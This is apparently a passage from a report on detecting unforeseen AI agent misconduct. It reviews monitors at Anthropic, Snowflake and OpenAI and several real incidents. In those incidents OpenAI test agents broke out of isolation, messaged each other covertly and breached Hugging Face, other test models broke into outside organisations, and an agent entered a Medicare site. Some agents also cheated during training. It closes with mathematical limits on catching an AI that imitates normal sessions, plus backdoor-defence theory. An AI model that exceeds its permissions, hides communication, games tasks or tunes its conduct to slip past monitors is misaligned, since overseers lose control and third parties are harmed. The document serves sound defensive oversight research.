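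Anthropic's approach reduces how much people have to read. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company watches for misuse of a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer. A language model first summarises each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens. A second step combines hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report on how that person uses the system. The report includes a harm rating and cites typical interactions. If a reviewer agrees that the report suggests a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

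Combining summaries can reveal harm that no single interaction shows. One click on a website could be part of a software test, but thousands of clicks on advertisements suggest fraud. The model is given a list of possible harms and instructed to also flag clearly harmful use that the list doesn't cover. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list did not explicitly include. This shows that an open-ended instruction can catch harms that are obvious once someone looks. It is weaker evidence that such an instruction would catch conduct that looks routine, such as the `git log` copying that a language model judged to be an ordinary investigation step.

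Anthropic's staff judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether there was harm. They also measured the precision and detection rate of the harm ratings against human judgment, but Sumers and colleagues don't report the results. The monitoring focuses on what users do with the model, so its success doesn't show how well the same method would catch an agent acting on its own.

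### What alarms turned out to be in practice

Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis software, has published a rare count of what caused its monitor's alarms. The monitor reads whole sessions of AI agents, and the company tested it on a fixed set of its own internal data. Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions, checking the original request, the agent's actions, the evidence of authorisation and the outcome.

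| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| Needs more context | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision was therefore between 3.4% and 8.0%, depending on how many of the 28 unresolved sessions were true alarms. Most of the false alarms were legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. Snowflake found that neither the technique an agent used nor the monitor's confidence was a good substitute for knowing the context. The company wants its planned product to have evidence of ownership, authorisation and the scope of the request before an alarm goes to a person.

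These are a vendor's own figures, and Snowflake says they don't represent accuracy in production. The monitor is also not an anomaly detector. It looks for people misusing agents for cyberattacks, a danger its designers described in advance, though some confirmed cases involved agents that exceeded the apparent scope of a request. Since the company doesn't give the total number of sessions or the number of missed violations, nobody can work out the false-alarm rate or the detection rate. What the count does show is that about 29 alarms needed a careful review for each confirmed case, even with a described danger. (OpenAI also monitors its internal coding agents.)

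Snowflake also reports 98.2% accuracy for a faster monitor. Accuracy is not very informative when violations are rare. In the running example, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.999% accurate.

Investigating an alarm can take hours. Help Net Security reports that in the Abnormal AI survey, just over half of respondents said their organisations typically needed at least four hours from detecting a behavioural anomaly to finishing the investigation and repairs. This figure covers all kinds of anomalies, most of which may have nothing to do with AI agents. A false alarm probably takes less working time, because the figure measures elapsed time and includes repairs, which a false alarm doesn't need.

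As a rough upper estimate, suppose each alarm takes four hours to check. Checking the 107 alarms left after two stages would occupy nearly three people full-time, and checking the 10,008 from the first stage alone would take about 250 people. At 15 minutes each, one person could check the 107 alarms in less than a week, but the 10,008 would still need about 16 people. Whether this work is worthwhile depends on how much harm a violation does and, if the AI can adapt, on how the threshold changes its behaviour.

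Short-lived agents can be harder to investigate. One security chief quoted by Help Net Security described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A security team may see the network traffic but be unable to tell which agent produced it, especially if another process created the agent for a single job. Recording each agent's identity, task and permissions when it starts would save much of this work.

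### Can reviewers trust the explanation of an alarm?

A good explanation could help reviewers dismiss false alarms faster, but a plausible wrong one could lead them to accuse an innocent person or dismiss a real violation. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) examines explanations for detectors of employees who misuse their access. The main tests used simulated workplace logs with scripted misconduct. The detector is a language model trained further on innocent workers' records, and its anomaly score for each day is the mean surprisal of that day's record.

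The score depended partly on who the worker was, because each record included profile fields, such as the worker's position in the organisation and simulated personality, as well as activities. When the score covered the whole record, the AUROC for distinguishing a worker's days of misconduct from the same worker's normal days was 0.684. Counting only the surprisal of the activities raised it to 0.851. A high score for the whole record could just mean that the worker had an unusual profile. Hard-to-predict details in an agent's record, such as long identification numbers, can cause the same problem.

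The explanations consisted of features from a sparse autoencoder that were more active on days of misconduct than in a comparison group. Changing the comparison group or weighting workers equally replaced many of the selected features. In one dataset, the five original features were active on only 14 of 73 new days of misconduct, and all 14 came from two workers. These features may have described particular people more than misconduct in general.

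Angdembay then removed the selected features from the model's activations to see whether the detector relied on them. This made the model worse at predicting activities, but no more so on days of misconduct than on matched normal days. The detector therefore used these features, but not specifically to recognise misconduct.

Such a test needs a control, an edit to the activations that is as similar as possible to the removal but leaves the selected features in place. Similarity depends on how the researcher measures the size of an edit. One standard measure treats every neuron equally, and another accounts for how much each neuron usually varies. Angdembay calculated the smallest change to the measure that should make the difference between the removal and the control disappear, and calls the size of that change the *tipping radius*.

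In 33 of 34 runs with seven language models, the tipping radius was at most 18% of the distance between the two standard measures. Changing the measure by that amount in the least favourable direction removed at least 58% of the difference or reversed it. Random changes of the same size usually had little effect, so an ordinary robustness check could miss the problem. Many of these runs used general-purpose language models instead of insider-threat detectors, and the effects in several detectors were too small to measure reliably.

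Angdembay did not study human analysts or plain-language explanations written by a language model, such as those in Google's monitor, so it is unclear how often unreliable explanations lead to wrong decisions. But a reviewer can check a written explanation against the session if the explanation says which actions it refers to. Snowflake's monitor links each finding to the original events, and the reports that Anthropic's reviewers read cite particular interactions. An explanation that names only internal features gives a reviewer much less to check.

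## How have unforeseen AI actions been noticed in practice?

Snowflake's count of false alarms came from a test on stored data. OpenAI has published figures from a monitor it uses daily. The monitor is a language model that reads the sessions of the company's internal coding agents. By March 2026 the monitor had run for five months and covered tens of millions of sessions, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication. About 1,000 sessions triggered a moderate alert, and none triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misconduct such as coherent scheming.

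That is between one alert per 10,000 sessions and one per 100,000. An operator with a million sessions a month would then get 10 to 100 alerts, few enough for people to read. Many of OpenAI's alerts came from staff who provoked misbehaviour to test the monitor. Without knowing exactly how many, nobody outside the company can work out what share of the rest were real.

OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as additional incidents. This is a fairly easy test, because employees report what strikes them as wrong. Both the employees and the monitor could miss misconduct that looks like routine work.

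The monitor looks mainly for described categories of behaviour. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI lists categories for the expanded version of this monitoring, including deception, cheating, leaking data, getting around security measures, sabotage and destructive behaviour. These are broad enough to cover many actions that nobody described individually. But the monitor checks sessions against categories of misconduct rather than a reference set, so it could pass a very unusual action that fits none of them.

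The absence of top-level alerts also applies only to the sessions the monitor covered. OpenAI had concentrated this kind of monitoring on internal coding, but its agents' most serious known misconduct happened in research work, such as testing new models.

### What OpenAI noticed before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The agents were not supposed to have access to the internet or to one another. But many of them communicated through an internal service meant for distributing software, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

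OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before this. Its agents began leaving messages for one another on 12 May, during training. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent doing this and also saw agents using the internet without permission.

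On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many of a network's entry points to see which respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the software service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The agents then used the service so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. The outage triggered another alert the next day, and responders discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and let the tests resume on 7 July. OpenAI writes that the leaders of incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages at the time. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July.

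Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some could have triggered an earlier response. The 27 June alert is the most instructive, because the tool worked and the responders found the right cause two weeks before the breach. The responders may have thought a port sweep was normal for agents in a hacking test. If so, they made much the same mistake as the language model that classified copying a repair from a project's history as routine.

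OpenAI also points out that agents can misbehave in new ways that don't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Whenever an alarm flags an unmodelled action, someone has to decide how serious it is, and there may be no procedure or responsible team for that kind of event.

A reference set might not have helped much by July. Agents had been exchanging messages through the service for weeks, so a detector trained on unchecked records from May and June could have classified the messages as normal. The volume might still have stood out, because more than 50 agents sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of the first message on the main message board in July.

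### The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents

The alert that finally led to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, after a security tool detected unusual requests involving identities and permissions in OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the tool learned what was usual from past records or followed a fixed rule, so it's unclear whether this was anomaly detection in the strict sense.

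Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors. Even when an alert is correct, responders can therefore act on it too late.

At first, nobody connected this alert with Hugging Face, which had publicly disclosed the break-in three days earlier. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. OpenAI made the connection nine days after its agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This fits what people familiar with the investigation told reporters, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

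OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI expanded this monitoring after learning what the agents had done, so the breach can no longer test whether the monitoring detects unforeseen actions. An alert more than a day ahead would also be less of an improvement than it sounds, since the port-sweep alert came two weeks before the breach.

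The change in how staff respond may matter more. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof, but it would not help if responders wrongly concluded that an alert was false.

### How Hugging Face noticed the intruders

The clearest success for anomaly detection was at Hugging Face, the company under attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an anomaly-detection pipeline with the first signal. The pipeline uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in security data. Several signals together revealed the break-in.

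Dubach, a blogger who summarised a later report from Hugging Face, writes that the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Hugging Face therefore noticed them within about two days. The agents had moved through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that staff may not have looked at the first signal immediately.

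Hugging Face was also well placed to use this approach because its pipeline watched its own servers, where the agents were outsiders who behaved unlike legitimate users. For OpenAI, the same agents were insiders doing assigned work, so their misconduct was harder to distinguish from the job. The disclosure doesn't give the pipeline's false-alarm rate, so it shows that the method can work but not how much effort it takes to handle false alarms.

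Hugging Face noticed the intrusion without learning who was responsible. In its disclosure on 16 July, it described an autonomous AI attacker running on an unknown language model. To reconstruct the attack, the company used language-model agents to read a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. A team that plans to have a language model check its alarms should test beforehand whether safety filters will block the evidence.

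### Searching old records at Anthropic

Anthropic found its incidents by searching old records. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests to see whether its models had also reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 past runs, a model had gained unauthorised access to the systems of one of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, so at least one went unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks.

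The tests had internet access by mistake. One model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. A third model broke into a company's web application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it found all three incidents in two days. OpenAI's disclosure had described a kind of action that nobody had modelled, so people could search for it. This is a strong argument for keeping complete records, since a later search can find misconduct that nobody knew how to recognise at the time. But Anthropic found these incidents only after the harm was done, and it started looking only because another company's agents had caused a public incident.

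Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The model had published its package on a public registry, where an automatic security system removed it after about an hour, but this didn't reveal the rest of the incident or lead anyone back to Anthropic.

Six cases in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. This is one of the few published figures that resemble a base rate, and is about four times the rate assumed for the operator with a million sessions. The figure covers only hacking tests in which a model could have reached the internet, and only the cases that Anthropic found. Ordinary work could have a much lower rate of break-ins and a higher rate of other kinds of misconduct.

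An anomaly detector might have missed these runs as they happened if it checked only what the agents did, because the tests told them to break into computers. It might have caught them if it also recorded where each connection went, because a connection to the open internet should have been very rare in a reference set of properly isolated runs. Anthropic thinks that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

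### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records or personal information.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delays from emails and text messages released by the Australian government. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the access, after a search of what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, 12 weeks after the access.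 The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

The website repeatedly refused the agent's requests before the agent got in, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report citing the prime minister. Repeated refusals followed by a success could be a warning sign even when nobody knows the visitor is an AI. But Services Australia began investigating only after it read OpenAI's email, so either the refusals raised no alarm or nobody followed up on the alarm.

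This case is closer to everyday agent use than the hacking tests are. Nobody had asked the agent to break into anything, and most of its task was to look for information online. A detector that recorded only "visited a government website" would probably have flagged nothing unusual. One that recorded how the agent responded to refusals, or whether it wrote anything to the server, would have had more data for judging whether the agent's behavior was unusual.

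### What the later searches found

OpenAI also found changes that would have been hard to see in any one session. After the Hugging Face breach, it used language models to review the written reasoning and actions in past training runs. Cheating had become more common during the runs that contributed to the breach. Most of it involved finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history, as the coding agents in *Hodoscope* also did. OpenAI notes that a good agent should sometimes find shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide which ones count as cheating.

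In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, while the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. A monitor that counted only the total would have missed this change. Tracking each kind of communication separately could have revealed it, if someone had thought to distinguish them.

Based on the review, an operator could also give extra attention to long sessions on tasks that agents rarely complete. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and some of these may be impossible. Yet these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents were also more likely to join in when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer. However, this evidence comes from a single incident in an unusual setting.

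### The cases side by side

The delays in the table run from the earliest known misconduct of the kind described to the first time someone noticed it. OpenAI and Hugging Face have separate rows for the July breach because they noticed it in different ways.

| What the AI did | First signal | Delay | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in training at OpenAI left messages for one another | Staff saw an agent doing it | About 2 weeks | An internal OpenAI team |
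| Agents took control of an internal OpenAI service | Security alert about a port sweep | About 1 day, but the run continued | OpenAI's on-call responders |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | Anomaly detection, with a language model sorting the signals | At most about 2 days | Hugging Face |
| The same break-in, as noticed by OpenAI | Security alert about unusual requests in OpenAI's own systems | 9 days | OpenAI, after comparing evidence with Hugging Face |
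| Models broke into three organisations during Anthropic's tests | Search of old records | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | Anthropic |
| An agent entered the Medicare statistics site | Search of old records | Up to 54 days | OpenAI |

Incidents that set off alarms were noticed within days, whereas the searches found incidents that were weeks or months old, partly because a search starts only when something prompts it. The alarms mostly came from ordinary security tools that watched networks and servers. Judging by the companies' descriptions, none of the first signals came from a detector that compares an agent's sessions or activations with a reference set. That doesn't show that such detectors fail, because the companies may not have been running any.

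Several other incidents are left out here because it is unclear what first revealed them. ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, cites a news report about an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes too far ahead and removed another customer from a waiting list. That customer might have been in a good position to notice, but ASD doesn't say who did. Axios mentions that Meta's models also hacked real systems during testing, and bzh.life briefly reports that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May.

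### What the table cannot show

The table includes only misconduct that someone noticed, and unnoticed misconduct may well be different. Five of the six rows involve breaking into or taking over computer systems. That may reflect what AI systems do wrong, but it may also reflect what people look for. Security tools are built to find intrusions, and Anthropic searched specifically for models that had reached the internet. Neither method would be likely to catch an agent that used permissions it already had to share a customer's data too widely.

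The average delay in the table is probably also shorter than the average across all cases that people will eventually discover. For example, an action from June 2026 that takes two years to come to light can't be in the table yet.

Companies also decide what to publish. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically, with independent researchers investigating the most serious ones or at least reviewing the results. Even the outside investigation at OpenAI doesn't settle how well the company noticed the problem. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's own investigation process, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. The dates of OpenAI's internal alerts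 still depend on OpenAI's account.

The public record also leaves out the alerts that responders dismissed correctly. People outside OpenAI know about the port-sweep alert of 27 June because a breach followed. OpenAI's security tools may have raised many similar alerts about harmless runs. If there were only two or three, stopping the run would have been an easy decision, but if there were hundreds, a rule to stop every flagged run would have halted much of the testing.

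## What can a detector achieve when the AI knows what looks normal?

Most published detection rates are for violations that nobody designed to look normal. An AI agent may have a good idea of what normal sessions look like, since it has produced many of them itself. If it uses that knowledge to choose its actions, the detection rate depends less on the detector's design than on how closely those actions resemble normal ones.

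### A cap on every detector

Let $P(x)$ be the probability of a session record $x$ under normal conduct, and $Q(x)$ its probability under the conduct the detector is supposed to catch. Let $a(x)$ be the chance that the detector raises an alarm on that record. The false-alarm rate $F$ is the sum of $a(x)P(x)$ over all possible records, and the detection rate $D$ is the sum of $a(x)Q(x)$. Therefore

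$$D - F = \sum_x a(x)\,\bigl(Q(x)-P(x)\bigr) \le \sum_{x:\,Q(x)>P(x)} \bigl(Q(x)-P(x)\bigr) = \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

The inequality holds because the sum is largest when the detector flags exactly the records that are more likely under $Q$. The sum on the right is the total variation distance between the two distributions.

Suppose 90% of the refund shop's normal sessions contain no export of customer data, 8% contain one and 2% contain several. For a misbehaving agent, the shares are 85%, 10% and 5%. The distance between the two distributions is 2 + 3 = 5 percentage points. A detector that flags any export has a false-alarm rate of 10% and a detection rate of 15%, and the 5-point difference reaches the cap. A detector that flags only repeated exports has a false-alarm rate of 2% and a detection rate of 5%, a difference of 3 points.

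Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, states the same bound in terms of balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of innocent cases that pass. Balanced accuracy can't exceed $\frac12 + \frac12\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. This limit is the same for a simple counter and the most capable language model, given the same record.

When the cap is meant to apply to single violations, $Q$ should cover only the sessions that contain one. An agent that behaves normally in 99 sessions out of 100 and does something unmistakable in the other is within 0.01 of normal overall, yet a detector could catch every violation.

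### Putting numbers on "close to normal"

Another measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

which comes out in units called nats because of the natural logarithm. Pinsker's inequality connects it to the cap:

$$D - F \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}$$

With a divergence of 0.0002 nats per session, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{0.0001}$, or 0.01. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate then catches at most 2% of the sessions it should catch. An agent that exports data in 51% of sessions instead of the usual 50%, but otherwise behaves normally, has almost exactly this divergence.

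Pinsker's inequality is generous to the detector when false alarms are rare. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) describes a way of proving it that gives a tighter limit, by reducing each distribution to two outcomes. Here those are "alarm" and "no alarm", and the reduction can only lower the divergence, so

$$D\ln\frac{D}{F} + (1-D)\ln\frac{1-D}{1-F} \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

At a 1% false-alarm rate and 0.0002 nats, this limits the detection rate to about 1.2%. The operator with a million sessions a month needed a false-alarm rate of about 8 in a million. At that rate, the detector catches at most roughly one violation in 8,700.

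The 0.0002 is an illustration, not a measurement of any real AI. An agent that has to achieve something harmful may be unable to stay anywhere near that close to normal. For example, an agent stealing a whole database has to move the data.

### Pooling sessions

The operator can also look at many sessions together. Total variation distance is awkward to calculate for a batch, but the divergences of independent sessions add up. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012) uses this fact to bound a different kind of detector. For 2,500 independent sessions at 0.0002 nats each, the total is 0.5 nats, and Pinsker's inequality caps the total variation distance for the batch at 0.5.

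The inequality becomes useless at 2 nats, where its cap reaches 1. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) gives an alternative for larger divergences, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}}$$

The table uses whichever cap is lower. Its last column gives the detection rate of the best possible test in the export example, where the share of sessions with an export rises from 50% to 51%.

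| Sessions in the batch | Total divergence (nats) | Cap on $D-F$ | Best detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 1.02% |
| 2,500 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.93 | 37% |
| 40,000 | 8 | above 0.99 | 95% |

With 2,500 sessions, the change adds 25 exports to an expected 1,250, an increase of only one standard deviation of chance variation. With 40,000 sessions, it adds 400, which is four standard deviations. The operator handles that many sessions in little more than a day. Xu gives the general rule that distinguishing two distributions a distance $\varepsilon$ apart can take on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations, which is 10,000 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01.

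Pooling also limits how much misconduct can build up unnoticed. One standard deviation is 25 exports in 2,500 sessions and 500 in a million, so an AI can hide only 20 times as many extra exports across 400 times as many sessions.

Pooling does not help catch a single violation. If one session in a batch of 40,000 comes from $Q$ and the rest are normal, the other 39,999 have the same distribution as in a batch with no violation. They therefore carry no information about whether the violation happened, and the cap stays at 0.01. Pooling also assumes that normal conduct does not change. If customers start asking for slightly more exports, the test raises the same alarm as it would for violations, and a larger batch makes this false alarm more likely.

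### What the record leaves out

The probabilities in these formulas describe the record, not everything the agent did. If $g$ turns a full session into the record that the detector reads, the *data-processing inequality* gives

$$\mathrm{TV}\bigl(g(P),g(Q)\bigr) \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

where $g(P)$ and $g(Q)$ are the distributions of the records. The reason is simple: any rule for raising alarms on the record is also a rule for raising alarms on the full session, so someone with the full session can do at least as well. The same inequality holds for divergence.

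Suppose normal agents email the customer list to an outside address in 0.1% of sessions, and a misbehaving agent does so in every session where it commits a violation. If the log records the address, the distance between normal and violating sessions is at least 0.999. If the log records only "sent an email", and every session of both kinds includes an email, the distance can be zero.

Xu built a test in which an assistant serves several customers, and the violation is to answer one customer with another's personal data. In the hardest version, the wrong value is exactly as plausible as the right one, so leaks and correct answers have the same distribution. Nine language models that read the exchange did no better than chance, as the bound requires. Xu then gave six models the correct stored value and told them to compare it with the answer, and all six scored 100%.

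A monitor won't always have the correct value, but it may be able to run the request again after changing the other customers' data. If the answer changes, the assistant was using data it shouldn't have used. Balanced accuracy averaged 90.0% with this second run and an explicit rule for comparing the two answers, but 50.4% when Xu only asked the models to imagine the second run. The extra data from the second run raised the limit on accuracy, which instructions alone could not do.

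A detector may perform far below its cap. When the leaked value was obviously the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address, a 20-line program caught every leak without a false alarm. The nine language models averaged a balanced accuracy of only 60.9%. In a comparison that told models what to check, the average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. So even against an AI that knows what looks normal, some of a detector's errors may come from using the evidence poorly, which the defender can fix.

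Recording more data can't lower the cap on what a detector can achieve, but it can make a crude detector worse. Xu's narrow comparison, which checked only the field the customer had asked for, caught 99.7% of leaks in that field but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. A broad comparison caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean answers, because harmless details vary from run to run. If 20 harmless details each vary independently 10% of the time, a rule that flags any difference raises a false alarm in 88% of clean cases.

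### Looking normal also limits the harm

An AI that keeps its conduct close to normal gives up some of its ability to do damage. Suppose a session's harm $h(x)$ lies between 0 and some maximum $H$. Putting $h(x)/H$ in place of $a(x)$ in the first proof gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h] - \mathbb{E}_P[h] \le H\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

If a session can cost the shop at most $1,000 and the distance is 0.01, the AI's conduct costs at most $10 more per session than normal conduct, on average.

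The distance only has to cover the variables that determine harm. If conduct matches normal conduct on all of them, it does no more harm on average, however strange it is otherwise. For this argument, a designer therefore only needs to record these variables, such as where data went and who received money, provided that the designer can identify them.

That condition is hard to meet. The match has to cover combinations of variables, not just each one separately. An agent could pay the normal number of refunds, in normal amounts, to the normal number of accounts, and still send the largest ones to people who had returned nothing. Harm can also depend on several sessions together, or on what somebody does months later with a password the agent saved. If the operator doesn't record these things, conduct can match the record and still be much more harmful than normal.

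### Quantilizers and rare disasters

A related bound comes from work on building safer agents. Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of ordinary actions instead of always taking the best one. For example, a 0.1-quantilizer might rank the actions a person would plausibly take and choose randomly among the top 10%.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the property behind Taylor's guarantee: a quantilizer takes any action at most $1/q$ times as often as the ordinary distribution does. If $Q(x) \le P(x)/q$ for every $x$, and the cost $c(x)$ is never negative, then

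$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_x Q(x)c(x) \le \frac1q\sum_x P(x)c(x) = \frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_P[c]$$

The expected cost is therefore at most 10 times normal when $q$ is 0.1 and at most 100 times normal when $q$ is 0.01. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, also explains this.

Replacing the cost with the chance of an alarm gives $D \le F/q$. If the false-alarm rate is 8 in a million and $q$ is 0.1, an AI that obeys the limit would trigger an alarm at most 80 times in a million sessions. The limit therefore restricts both how much harm the AI does and how often a detector with a low false-alarm rate catches it.

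For catastrophes, a limit of "ten times normal" may be far too high. Suppose ordinary conduct has a one-in-a-billion chance per session of causing a disaster. At a million sessions a month, the operator would expect one disaster about every 83 years. At ten times that risk, it would expect one about every eight years, and at a hundred times, one about every ten months. Nobody is likely to know the original probability, since the disaster probably hasn't happened yet. For the same reason, the operator can hardly check the limit by watching sessions and would have to build it into the AI.

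Carey adds that the guarantee disappears if effects the designer didn't measure can be arbitrarily good as well as bad. Suppose 1% of ordinary actions save $1,000 and another 1% lose $1,000, so the average cost is zero. A 0.1-quantilizer could take the losing actions 10% of the time and never take the saving ones, at an average cost of $100. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the ratios multiply. With $q$ at 0.1, a sequence of three choices can become 1,000 times as likely as under ordinary conduct.

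A small divergence gives even less protection. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is about rewards in AI training, but its theorem applies equally to harm. For any heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily small divergence from it and an arbitrarily large average.

For example, suppose the chance that a normal session costs more than $t$ dollars is $1/t^2$ for any $t$ above 1, so the average cost is $2. If one session in 100,000 instead costs more than $10 million, the average rises to about $202, but the divergence is still just under 0.0002 nats. A limit on the ratio would rule this out, because those sessions are a billion times more likely than before. A detector that records costs could also easily spot each of them, but only after the money had been lost.

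With light tails, the problem goes away. Kwa and colleagues prove that the difference in averages then shrinks to zero as the divergence does. A hard limit on the harm a single session can do, such as a cap on refunds or read-only access to a database, has a similar effect. With such a limit, staying close to normal constrains the harm from the worst cases as well as the typical ones.

### Defence against an attacker who knows the detector

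Keenan and colleagues note that published tests have found that informed opponents can sharply reduce the performance of monitors that read activations. Some theory also addresses when a defender can win even though the opponent knows the detection method. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game about backdoors.

The attacker first chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ that answers 0 or 1. One input is then picked at random as the trigger $x^*$. The attacker builds a second function $f^*$ that gives the opposite answer to $f$ on the trigger but differs from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, with equal probability, and must decide which.

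The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. If attackers could choose the trigger, or pick $f$ after seeing it, the original and altered functions could swap roles, and no method would reliably tell them apart.

When computing time is unlimited, the best confidence the defender can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta(d\varepsilon)$ means "proportional to $d\varepsilon$, up to constant factors". The number $d$ is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible the class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers.

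The winning method works like an anomaly detector for functions. The defender takes a sample of the suspect function's answers, small enough that it probably contains no altered ones, and uses it to predict the answer on the input in question. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises an alarm if the majority prediction differs from the function's actual answer. When $d$ is 10 and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the proof guarantees a success rate of at least about 99.98%. When $d$ is 100,000, with the same $\varepsilon$, it guarantees nothing better than chance. A large language model is probably much more flexible than that, so the theorem gives little direct assurance that the method would work on one.

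Defence is harder when computing time is limited. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists for any class of functions that a fast algorithm can learn. But if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, there is no fast defence for general circuits of reasonable size, because an attacker can scramble the circuit so thoroughly that studying it doesn't help the defender.

A decision tree answers by following a series of yes-or-no checks. When all inputs are equally likely, it can be defended with very little computation by counting the checks it makes before answering and raising an alarm if there are too many. This works because behaviour that appears on very few inputs needs a long path, and ordinary inputs rarely follow one. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, a random input has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of going through 30 or more checks.

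This defence is a simple example of mechanistic anomaly detection because it examines how the function reaches its answer rather than the answer itself. It doesn't extend easily to other functions. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula with a backdoor in which every part receives only common combinations of inputs, even on the trigger, so checking each part separately for unusual combinations would find nothing.

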